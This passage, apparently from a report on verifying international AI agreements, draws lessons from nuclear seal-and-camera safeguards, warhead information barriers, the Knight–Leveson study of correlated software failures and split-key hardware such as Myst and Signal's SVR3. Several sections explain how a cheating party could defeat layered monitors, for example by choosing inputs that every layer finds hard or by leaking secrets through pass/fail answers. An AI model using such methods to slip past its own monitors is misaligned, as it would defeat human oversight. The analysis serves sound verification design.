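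Suppose the lights fail one night, so the camera records darkness, but the seal is intact at the next inspection. Under the 2001 glossary, a dual system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data agree with the operator's declarations, and neither device shows evidence of tampering. The intact seal therefore does not make up for the dark pictures, and inspectors have to take whatever follow-up actions the IAEA's plan for that facility prescribes. The glossary has no separate rule for cases where one device fails and the other works.

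The glossary says that an anomaly doesn't by itself mean that material is missing, and that inspectors finally settle the matter by verifying the material. At a silo, they can check through the wall for gamma rays from caesium-137, a radioactive product found in spent fuel. Detecting these would show that spent fuel was there, though not that all of it was. If the seal had broken and the pictures showed a worker knocking it with a ladder, that would suggest an innocent explanation, but the inspectors would still have to follow up. The glossary also allows an "inconclusive" result, which may come from normal work that the operator declared in advance.

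If one working device were enough, a state could disable the camera, call it a malfunction, and then need to defeat only the seal. Requiring both to work prevents this but leads to more follow-up visits.

The devices may also send their records to shared equipment. At Embalse, the records from the cameras and radiation detectors go to cabinets in one office, which the IAEA has sealed. Anyone who could open a cabinet and alter the records undetected might defeat several instruments at once. The IAEA requires unattended instruments to authenticate their data. Its 2022 glossary says that if a component critical to an instrument's security is compromised, inspectors cannot use the instrument's information to draw conclusions.

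Inspectors will not be able to verify spent fuel again once an operator has sealed it in a disposal canister for burial. According to *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks*, an IAEA expert group therefore recommends dual measures while the fuel is on its way to disposal.

### Measuring a secret object

A warhead is much harder to inspect than civilian spent fuel, which is not a military secret and which the IAEA can monitor with seals and cameras it chooses itself. Suppose a state that has agreed to dismantle some of its nuclear weapons presents a closed container and says it holds a warhead. A detector could confirm that plutonium is inside by measuring the characteristic energies of its gamma rays. But the same measurement reveals the exact mix of isotopes, which the state may regard as secret. Giving inspectors unrestricted access to a warhead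 would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping other states to get nuclear weapons.

The usual answer is an information barrier, which *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) defines as a system of technical and procedural elements that lets inspectors confirm agreed attributes without receiving sensitive information. The detector sends its signal into a closed unit, which compares the measurement with criteria fixed beforehand and releases only an unclassified result, such as a green or red light. A diagram from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016) shows classified and unclassified signals going in and only unclassified data coming out.

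As with the network tap in the two-state data centre, neither side can trust a unit that the other built. Testing the device on known samples does not solve the problem, because a rigged unit could measure every sample correctly until it received a hidden signal, perhaps a particular sequence of button presses, and then show green regardless of what was in the container.

Even truthful yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if inspectors may choose a new threshold for each test of the same warhead. Each answer would halve the range in which the true isotope ratio could lie, so ten would narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides therefore have to agree on the threshold in advance and keep to it. The length of the measurement could also reveal information about the source's strength, since a stronger source produces enough gamma rays sooner.

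### CIVET and TRIS

American laboratories built some of the early information barriers. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, joined a high-resolution gamma-ray detector to a purpose-built computer. The computer had no memory that could keep measurements without power, which reassured the host that switching it off would erase any data about the warhead. Inspectors could trust the computer only as far as they could check that its circuits and program were the agreed ones.

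TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), from Sandia National Laboratories, compared each object with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides had accepted as genuine. A simpler, low-resolution detector is enough because the device only has to check whether two patterns match, not work out the plutonium's composition.

A template creates two further problems. The stored measurement is secret, so the host will want to keep it, and the inspectors need some assurance that the host hasn't replaced it. A commitment like the one in Cankaya's design could provide this by letting the inspectors hold the hash while the host holds the data. But the inspectors would still have to know that the first item was a real warhead. If the host supplies a convincing dummy at the start, the system will approve every matching dummy afterwards. Delegates at a 2011 workshop held by Norway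 and the United Kingdom discussed this as the "initialization problem".

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together to find out how both could trust the same device. The UK government explains that the team started with cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for plutonium, so that everyone could discuss the technical problems freely. In June 2009 the team took two prototypes into the field for the first time, during a mock inspection in Norway (UK government, 2010).

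The later version checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. A high ratio indicates weapons-grade plutonium. The unit is light, runs on batteries and uses standard commercial parts. The team wrote two versions of the software that do the same calculation, to learn which would be easier to check. One is in Ada, a high-level language, and the other is in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out. Ada is easier to read, but a reviewer must also trust the compiler that turns it into machine instructions.

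In autumn 2012 the team measured plutonium samples of a few hundred grams each at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from the European agency Euratom present. It then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They stress that it is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. A pass would also be limited evidence of a warhead, since a lump of weapons-grade plutonium could produce the same green light.

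### Choosing which unit to take apart

The joint design specifies the device, but the inspectors still need to know that the unit in front of them follows it, and they cannot simply take the unit away to examine it. The host won't let a unit leave once it has measured a warhead, because it may contain secrets. The host also won't allow a unit near a warhead after the inspectors have examined it in private, because they may have planted a bug in it.

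The host can avoid this problem by building several units to the agreed design. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and others to take apart. The host can accept any choice because it made all the units, and it doesn't know in advance which ones the inspectors will open. The UK government (2012) describes a similar bargain negotiated in a 2010 exercise, in which the host would supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

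Suppose the host supplies ten units. Inspectors use one, dismantle five, and always recognise a doctored unit when they open it. The host succeeds only if the unit in use is doctored and none of the five is.

| Doctored units out of ten | Chance that inspectors find one | Chance that the host cheats undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
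| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best strategy is to tamper with a single unit, and even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it needs to cheat in three separate inspections, each with ten new units, its chance of succeeding in all three is one in a thousand. This would deter a covert adversary quite well with little equipment.

The figures assume that the inspectors will recognise an alteration when they see one. A misplaced wire is easy to find, but a modified processor inside an ordinary package may not be, for the same reasons that make an advanced AI chip hard to verify. If the inspectors cannot detect the alteration, the host can put it into all ten units, and the 10% in the first row rises to 100%. Examining a randomly selected unit gives confidence about another only if the inspectors can examine the selected unit thoroughly.

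### A processor from the 1970s

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University looked for a processor that inspectors could examine thoroughly. They built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a chip from 1975 that ran the Apple II home computer. The prototype compares gamma-ray measurements with a template, which requires little computing power.

The chip's age helps in two ways. Its designers had no reason to hide a flaw that would mislead a warhead inspector decades later, and chips made before anyone thought of using them for inspections are probably free of one. Its structures are also large enough to see under an optical microscope, and enthusiasts have already mapped its circuits from photographs. The 6502 has fewer than 5,000 transistors. An H100 has at least 16 million times as many, and even one of the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch has about 40,000.

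The argument from age works only if the chips are old. A state could put a modern circuit into an old package, so inspectors would have to open some samples and compare them with chips from other sources. They would also have to check the detector, memory and circuit board around the processor, some of which may be new. But both sides can buy the chips independently on the second-hand market, so neither has to rely on the other as a supplier.

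### Why trust has stopped at simple devices

Governments have worked on these problems for a long time. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could verify secret forms of weapons material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers cooperation from 2000 to 2015 and still refers to potential future arms control. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an item is a warhead.

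One cause is the standard the equipment has to meet. Norway and the United Kingdom say that every party must be content that a device performs its agreed tasks "and nothing else". Inspectors can show that a device performs a task by watching it do so, but to rule out everything else they have to understand all its parts. Each extra function, library or memory chip adds to what they must examine. The two countries also found that it takes elaborate and time-consuming procedures to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guard it so that the result remains valid.

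The surroundings caused as much trouble as the electronics in the 2010 exercise, when Norwegian inspectors visited a British site standing in for a weapons facility. The host would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on those containers, or whether the host could fool the measurement. Even a perfect information barrier would not have helped them much, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

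More complex devices may still earn trust, despite this record. The UK–Norway project was a research collaboration, and no treaty deadline forced either government to pay for a finished product. At the 2011 workshop, delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons and from the United States agreed that jointly trusted systems still needed major development. IPNDV, a later partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, was more hopeful. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that tough challenges remain but that existing ideas should make monitored dismantlement possible.

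In their exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. They also came to think that inspectors who get on well with a helpful host may mistake trust for confidence. The two countries want to combine many elements, each of which may be weak alone, into a system that gives high confidence however little the parties trust each other.

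### What AI verification takes from this

Cankaya adopts the preference for simple devices. The security-critical parts of his design do little more than hash, compare and control what leaves the building, while separate and much faster machines do the heavy computing. The UK–Norway team hoped that two states could come to accept the same box, but he expects each state to accept only its own. His auditing environment would compare the answers of several computers and, like an information barrier, release only an agreed result.

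He keeps much of the physical side of nuclear inspection. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor the equipment continuously, inspectors would examine random samples of it, and seals would help but would never be the only protection against tampering. He also suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

Cankaya leaves open which procedure from nuclear, chemical and biological verification could settle whether an anomaly is a fault or an attack. The IAEA's practice offers part of an answer. The agency decides beforehand what counts as an acceptable result, doesn't treat a broken seal as proof of theft, and checks the material itself when the devices leave doubt. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is to rerun the recorded computation. But while inspectors can still measure the fuel in a silo after a camera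 fails, a computation that no tap recorded may leave nothing to check. An AI verifier would therefore need recording devices more reliable than the IAEA's cameras, or other evidence to cover the gaps.

Harack and colleagues also see limits to the nuclear comparison. They judge that agreements on transferring AI chips or knowledge are about as verifiable as older agreements on similarly sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy. But rules about what a data centre may compute are a new kind of problem. They think states could not verify such rules today but could after about five years of serious effort. Five years looks ambitious given that the UK–Norway Initiative spent eight reaching a laboratory device that checks one ratio, although a government programme with a treaty at stake would presumably have far more money and staff.

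The most important difference is that AI chips are general-purpose. An information barrier runs one fixed calculation on the signal from one detector. Plutonium emits the same gamma rays everywhere, but an AI workload has no such natural signature. To check a workload, the verifier needs machines that can run many kinds of model, and these are far too complex to examine the way Kütt and Glaser would examine a 6502. A computer built around that processor could not rerun any modern model in a useful time.

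Yes-or-no answers also protect secrets less well when there are many of them. A dismantlement inspection might produce a few dozen answers in a week. A system that screens a million workloads a day produces a million answers, which could carry up to 125 kilobytes of hidden information. That is far too little to leak a large model's weights, but more than enough for a password or an encryption key. To detect such leaks, the prover could look for suspicious patterns, since nearly every answer should be "yes", and could recompute the answers on its own machines.

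Finally, the rules for AI would change faster than inspectors have been able to approve equipment. The threshold for weapons-grade plutonium can stay the same for decades. Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may drastically increase what a given amount of computing can do, so a rule that was adequate when states signed it could soon be too loose. Cankaya therefore wants to deploy equipment within weeks or months and to reprogram the compliance checks without replacing the hardware. Under the nuclear approach, both sides would have to review each new program. Cankaya reduces this problem by separating recording from analysis, because a tap that only copies and hashes traffic can stay the same when the rules change. The machines that interpret the traffic would still have to change, and they are the hardest to inspect.

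## The Knight–Leveson experiment: do independently built systems fail independently?

If nobody can fully inspect the machines that interpret a data centre's traffic, the two states could run several machines built by different teams and compare the answers. This helps only if the machines make different mistakes. Software engineers had hoped for something similar from N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail on only one in a million.

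Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, noted that engineers were already relying on separately written programs to fail independently. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Yet no earlier experiment had properly tested the assumption of independence.

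### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program read simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of tests so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

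Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A single wrong result counted as a failure on that input. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

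| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Even if the programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. If P₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and P₁ the chance that exactly one does, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, independence predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap between the observed and predicted numbers in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

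In one pair of programs, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. Program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once. If they had been two verification layers, adding program 20 to program 8 would have caught nothing more.

### Why the programs failed together

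Copying is unlikely to explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis, since all of them involved programs from both universities. They did not blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

One common fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

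Four programmers made another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Yet this fault made several programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether two systems will fail independently just by checking whether they contain the same bugs.

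About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, testing may remove individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. The designers of two monitoring systems could likewise overlook the same way of hiding a computation, even if they work separately for rival states.

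### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics complained that the methods were casual, that the programmers were students, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be enough for such software. But the students had also tested their programs themselves, and the programs failed less often than the ones in those UCLA experiments that published failure rates. Students did write the programs, as they had in the UCLA experiments. The most experienced real-time programmer in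 the group made several of the same mistakes as others, though one person is not much evidence about professionals.

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, which found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team did test for independence, using twenty programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it. Repeating the result with different programs answers the critics better than any argument about the original ones.

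Another objection was that programs giving different wrong answers should not count as failing together, since they would not form a majority for any one wrong answer. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that produces no answer has failed too. They are right about an aircraft, but the objection is partly valid for a verifier, because if two computers rerun a workload and get different wrong results, the disagreement shows that something is wrong. However, if two layers report only "compliant" or "not compliant" and both miss a violation, they will always agree, because both will report "compliant".

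### How much diversity still helps

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using three versions greatly reduced failures, but far less than independence would imply. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. The average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Using three versions also helped a great deal in the NASA experiment, where the corresponding rates were 6,000 in a million for a single program and 200 for a group of three.

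Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that all the controlled experiments they knew of found a similar improvement on average. They warn that the average hides a lot of variation, since some groups of three programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment were less reliable than some single programs. This variation matters to a verifier, who has only one system and needs to know how well that one works.

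Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 and related aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777, arguing that it would restrict communication between software and system engineers. Aarne and Petrie's proposals for security processors involve a similar choice. If two states design one processor together, each can catch the other's mistakes, but any mistake that both overlook will be in every device. If each state designs its own to a common specification, they are less likely to make the same design mistakes, but an error in the specification would still affect both.

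### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why separately written programs fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system might receive, this becomes

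P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true of real problems. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, while half of all programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. An average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. In fact, they would both fail on about a quarter of the remaining 1%, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as many.

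Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect larger groups of versions, using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty. With majority voting, five versions reduced the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while independence predicted more than five. A failure rate below one in a billion required seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence. Adding versions can even increase the failure rate on inputs where more than half of all programs fail, because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote. A verifier that investigates every alarm avoids this problem, since an extra layer can't outvote the others.

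Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a similar model for hardware, in which environmental stress replaces input difficulty. If one of two cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Two network taps in an overheated room would have the same problem.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so any differences arise by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

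P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose method B also has trouble with 1% of inputs, but none of the ones that trouble method A. The two programs would then never fail together, which is better than independence.

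This is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real project. The covariance was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in another experiment, though they describe the negative case as rather contrived. Even when the covariance is positive, two different but equally reliable methods do better on average than one. A very different method that is much less reliable may not be worth using.

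For a data centre, this favours combining a network tap with a power meter over using two kinds of tap, because a prover that disguises its traffic does not necessarily change how much power its chips use. But software has to interpret both signals, and two teams with the same mistaken idea of what a forbidden workload looks like could write programs that miss the same workload. Littlewood and colleagues make this point about industrial systems, where using different kinds of sensor makes losing all of them at once less likely but does not guarantee that the software behind them will fail independently.

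Both models also assume random inputs, whereas a prover chooses its own. If it knew which 1% of inputs were hard in the first example, it could use only those, and two programs would both fail on a quarter of its attempts rather than on 0.25%. It could find them through the rehearsals on replicas that Cankaya expects. The rate of 1,255 coincident failures in a million would then matter less than the existence of inputs that cause them.

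### AI models as programmers and inspectors

The high cost of writing a program several times discouraged wider use of N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made this much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program. But these versions may not be independent. One model asked to write the program 27 times may make the same mistake each time. Models from different companies may also fail on the same problems, since they are trained on much of the same public text.

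AI inspectors, models that would examine a prover's records for violations, raise the same concern. Two copies of one model are like two identical taps. Using models from different developers is a form of deliberate diversity, but the verifier has to measure how much it helps. It could give both inspectors the same disguised violations, then compare the rate at which both miss the same violation with the product of their separate miss rates. The Knight–Leveson result is a good reason not to assume that the two figures will match, although it doesn't show how far apart they would be for AI models.

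### The beta-factor

Reliability engineers often have too little data to model the difficulty of every input or environment, so they use a simpler method. The beta-factor, β, is the chance that when one channel of a redundant system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. For two identical channels that each fail with chance p, a standard approximation is

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

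With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 expected if failures were independent. Almost all of the 0.0011 comes from the first term.

Littlewood reports that some data exist for β between 0.07 and 0.4. His example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With realistic common causes of failure, each has to fail on less than 0.5% of demands.

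The method assumes that common causes account for a fixed proportion of failures, so improving each channel also lowers its estimate of the failures they share. Littlewood warns that shared faults may differ in kind from those in a single channel, in which case extensive work on the separate channels might hardly reduce them. He found little hard evidence either way. The reported values also come from ordinary failures, not from attacks by an opponent looking for a common weakness. A verifier is therefore safer estimating common-cause failures separately than assuming that they decrease as the layers improve.

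### Where to spend effort

Take again the three layers that miss a violation with chances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and together miss 0.6% if they fail independently. The earlier calculation for forged chip signatures works for any common cause, such as a compromised computer that collects the layers' reports. With a 2% chance that one cause defeats all three, the chance that they all miss becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 ≈ 0.026

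or 2.6%, more than three quarters of which comes from the common cause. If detection wipes out the gain from cheating, and being caught costs 100 units as before, the largest gain these layers would deter falls from about 16,600 to about 3,800.

The verifier could try to improve the system in several ways:

| Change | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Halve the miss rate of the best layer | 2.3% |
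| Add a layer that misses half the time and has the same common cause | 2.3% |
| Make all three layers perfect apart from the common cause | 2.0% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 1.6% |
| Add a layer that misses half the time but escapes the common cause | 1.3% |

The fourth layer detects violations equally well in both rows where it appears, but it is much more useful when the common cause can't defeat it. That may only require giving the layer its own signing key and its own way of reporting to the verifier.

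The verifier should therefore first look for anything its layers have in common, and prefer a crude but independent layer to a better one that shares a weakness with the others. This advice would be wrong if the common cause were very rare. If its chance were 0.01%, halving it would barely change the total of 0.61%, whereas halving one layer's miss rate would cut the total to about 0.31%.

### Testing the layers together

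The 2% in this example is an assumption. A verifier could estimate the real figure by staging violations in a test data centre with all the layers running and counting how many get past every layer. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system has to handle about 4,600 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand. By the same reasoning, about 460 staged violations, each caught by at least one layer, would give 99% confidence that the chance of every layer missing a violation is below 1%.

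Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently at the extreme levels of reliability life-critical software needs. A treaty verifier can often deter cheating even if it misses violations much more often than aircraft software could be allowed to fail, so it doesn't have to demonstrate such high reliability.

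But these statistics apply only if the staged violations resemble the ones the prover will attempt, so the verifier would also need people to search for single attacks that defeat several layers. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson for software. They observed that hardware designers look systematically for shared ways of failing and change their designs to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance.

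## Dividing trust among chips from different makers: Myst and Signal

Some designers of cryptographic hardware deliberately remove shared ways of failing by dividing a secret key among chips from different makers, so that no single chip ever holds the whole key. This is most useful for a key that much else depends on, such as the one that signs licences for Petrie's off-switch or those near the top of NVIDIA's hierarchy. Two systems have applied the method to commercial hardware. Myst is a research prototype from 2017, and SVR3 is a service that the messaging company Signal designed for users who lose their phones.

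### Splitting a secret into shares

Secret sharing splits a secret into several numbers, called shares, so that only someone with enough of them can recover it. Suppose the secret is 7 and arithmetic wraps around at 11, so that 12 counts as 1. In a 3-of-3 scheme, where all three shares are needed, the first two are random, say 4 and 9, and the third makes the total 7. Here the third share is 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which wraps around to 7. Someone who has only the 4 and the 9 knows nothing about the secret, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 10 and each would give a different total.

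In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two shares are enough to recover the secret. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is 7 + 5x. The shares are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 6 and 0 modulo 11. Two points determine the line and therefore its height at x = 0, which is the secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret lies on some line through that point.

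Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long. Threshold cryptography goes further than secret sharing because the chips use their shares to sign or decrypt without ever assembling the key.

### Generating a key that no chip holds

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, a design for building trustworthy cryptographic hardware from chips that nobody trusts individually. Myst keeps the key secret as long as at least one chip in a group is honest. It does not try to find the sabotaged chips, and nobody needs to know which chip is honest.

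The mathematics uses a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply G by a number x, but nobody can feasibly work back from x·G to x. The private key is therefore x and the public key is x·G. Three chips generate a key pair together as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number xᵢ and computes the point Yᵢ = xᵢ·G.
2. It sends the other chips a hash of Yᵢ, which commits it to that point.
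3. After receiving all the hashes, it reveals Yᵢ.
4. Each chip checks the revealed points against the hashes, and stops if any of them does not match.
5. The chips add up the points to get the public key, Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃.

The private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no chip ever computes this sum.

The hashes prevent a sabotaged chip from choosing its point after it receives the others. Without them, chip 3 could wait for Y₁ and Y₂, pick a number z, and announce z·G − Y₁ − Y₂ as its own point. The public key would then be z·G, and chip 3 would hold the whole private key, z.

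Adding the shares also protects against accidental flaws. Mavroudis and colleagues cite researchers who were able to break 184 public keys of Taiwanese citizens because smartcards had generated them with faulty random numbers. In Myst, one chip with a good random number generator is enough to make the key unpredictable.

### Decrypting and signing with shares

To encrypt a message M, written as a point on the curve, the sender picks a random number r and sends two points, C₁ = r·G and C₂ = M + r·Y. Each chip uses its own share xᵢ to compute −xᵢ·C₁ and returns the result to the host, the computer that asked for the decryption. The host adds the three results to C₂, which cancels r·Y and leaves M.

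Signing takes two rounds, and the chips can do the first in advance:

1. Each chip creates a fresh secret number rᵢ and sends the host rᵢ·G. The host adds these points to get R.
2. To sign a message, the host sends the chips R and the hash of the message. Each chip hashes these together to get a number e, and returns sᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ·e.
3. The host adds the replies to get s. The signature is s and e.

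Anyone with the public key can compute s·G + e·Y, which should equal R, and check that hashing R with the message gives e. The chips do not use the same rᵢ twice, because someone who saw both replies could subtract one from the other and solve for xᵢ.

### Three chips out of 120

The prototype has 120 smartcards on a purpose-built circuit board, divided into 40 groups of three. The cards in each group come from three different manufacturers. The large number of cards is for speed. To steal a group's key, an attacker has to compromise all three cards in that group, but none in the other groups.

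If each chip is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of k chips keeps its key secret is

P(secure) = 1 − p^k

With p = 0.1 and three chips, the chance of keeping the key safe is 0.999. Cost grows in proportion to the number of chips, k, while the chance of losing the key shrinks exponentially.

Several groups can hold the same key to share the work or replace a group that breaks down. This gives the attacker more targets. If 1% of chips are compromised at random, the chance that all three chips in a given group are compromised is one in a million. With 40 groups holding the same key, the chance that at least one group is fully compromised is about 40 in a million. But if the sabotage comes from the manufacturers, every group has the same weak chips, so the number of groups hardly matters.

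Dividing the key adds little time. A decryption takes 119 milliseconds and a signature 517. In tests with up to ten chips, the group size made almost no difference to these times, because the chips work simultaneously. Generating a key takes 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, because the chips must exchange messages. With all 40 groups working, the board can perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. This would be ample for a key near the top of a hierarchy, which is seldom used to sign anything.

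Myst tolerates a malicious controller (the chip that passes messages between the smartcards), but it needs an honest operator to choose and set up the smartcards. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that the cards' software is sound and that an attacker cannot breach every maker's supply chain. If one company designed all the chips and different factories made them, Myst would protect only against sabotage in the factories.

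### Recovering a key with a short PIN

Signal encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them. A user who loses a phone may therefore lose the keys to the stored data. The company wants to let users recover their keys with a PIN, which may have only four digits. *A few thoughts about Signal’s Secure Value Recovery* (2020) points out that an attacker with the encrypted data could try all 10,000 such PINs in seconds or minutes. The original recovery service relied on Intel's SGX, which runs programs in an enclave, a protected area that the computer's owner should not be able to read. Anyone who broke SGX could have attacked every user's key.

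*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which uses Intel's SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's cloud, and Amazon's Nitro enclaves in its own cloud. An attacker has to compromise all three to get around the limit on guesses.

The method relies on an oblivious pseudorandom function. The enclave holds a secret key and the phone holds the PIN. Together they compute a random-looking number that depends on both. The phone learns the number, and the enclave learns neither the number nor the PIN. A backup and a recovery work roughly like this:

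1. The phone splits its secret into three shares, and each enclave creates a new key for that user.
2. The phone computes the function with each enclave and uses the three results to mask the three shares.
3. After losing the phone, the user logs in on a new one with a code sent by text message. The new phone checks each enclave's attestation.
4. The user enters the PIN, and the new phone obtains the same three results, unmasks the shares and combines them.

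A wrong PIN gives the wrong results, so the phone cannot recover the secret. The masked shares are useless without the enclaves' keys, so they can be kept elsewhere. *Add svr3 share-set store/retrieve* (ravi-signal, 2024) added code to Signal's main server, apparently to store them.

### Limiting the guesses

An enclave can't detect whether a PIN was right, so it counts every use of a user's key and deletes the key after a fixed number. The phone sets this allowance when it makes the backup and can renew it later. With an allowance of ten, an attacker who has compromised two of the enclaves still gets only ten guesses, because each guess also needs the third. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a one in a thousand chance of success, though many people choose more predictable PINs. An attacker who has compromised all three enclaves can make unlimited guesses, so a four-digit PIN then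 gives almost no protection.

An attacker with physical access to a server might also restore an earlier state of its memory, which would reset the count. Signal therefore runs each kind of enclave on several servers and requires most of them to agree on every use. In the production design, five of the seven must agree. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, so the attacker would have to reset three at the same time. With a simple majority of four, two sets might share only one server, and resetting that one could be enough. The drawback of the stricter rule is that the service stops when three servers fail rather than four.

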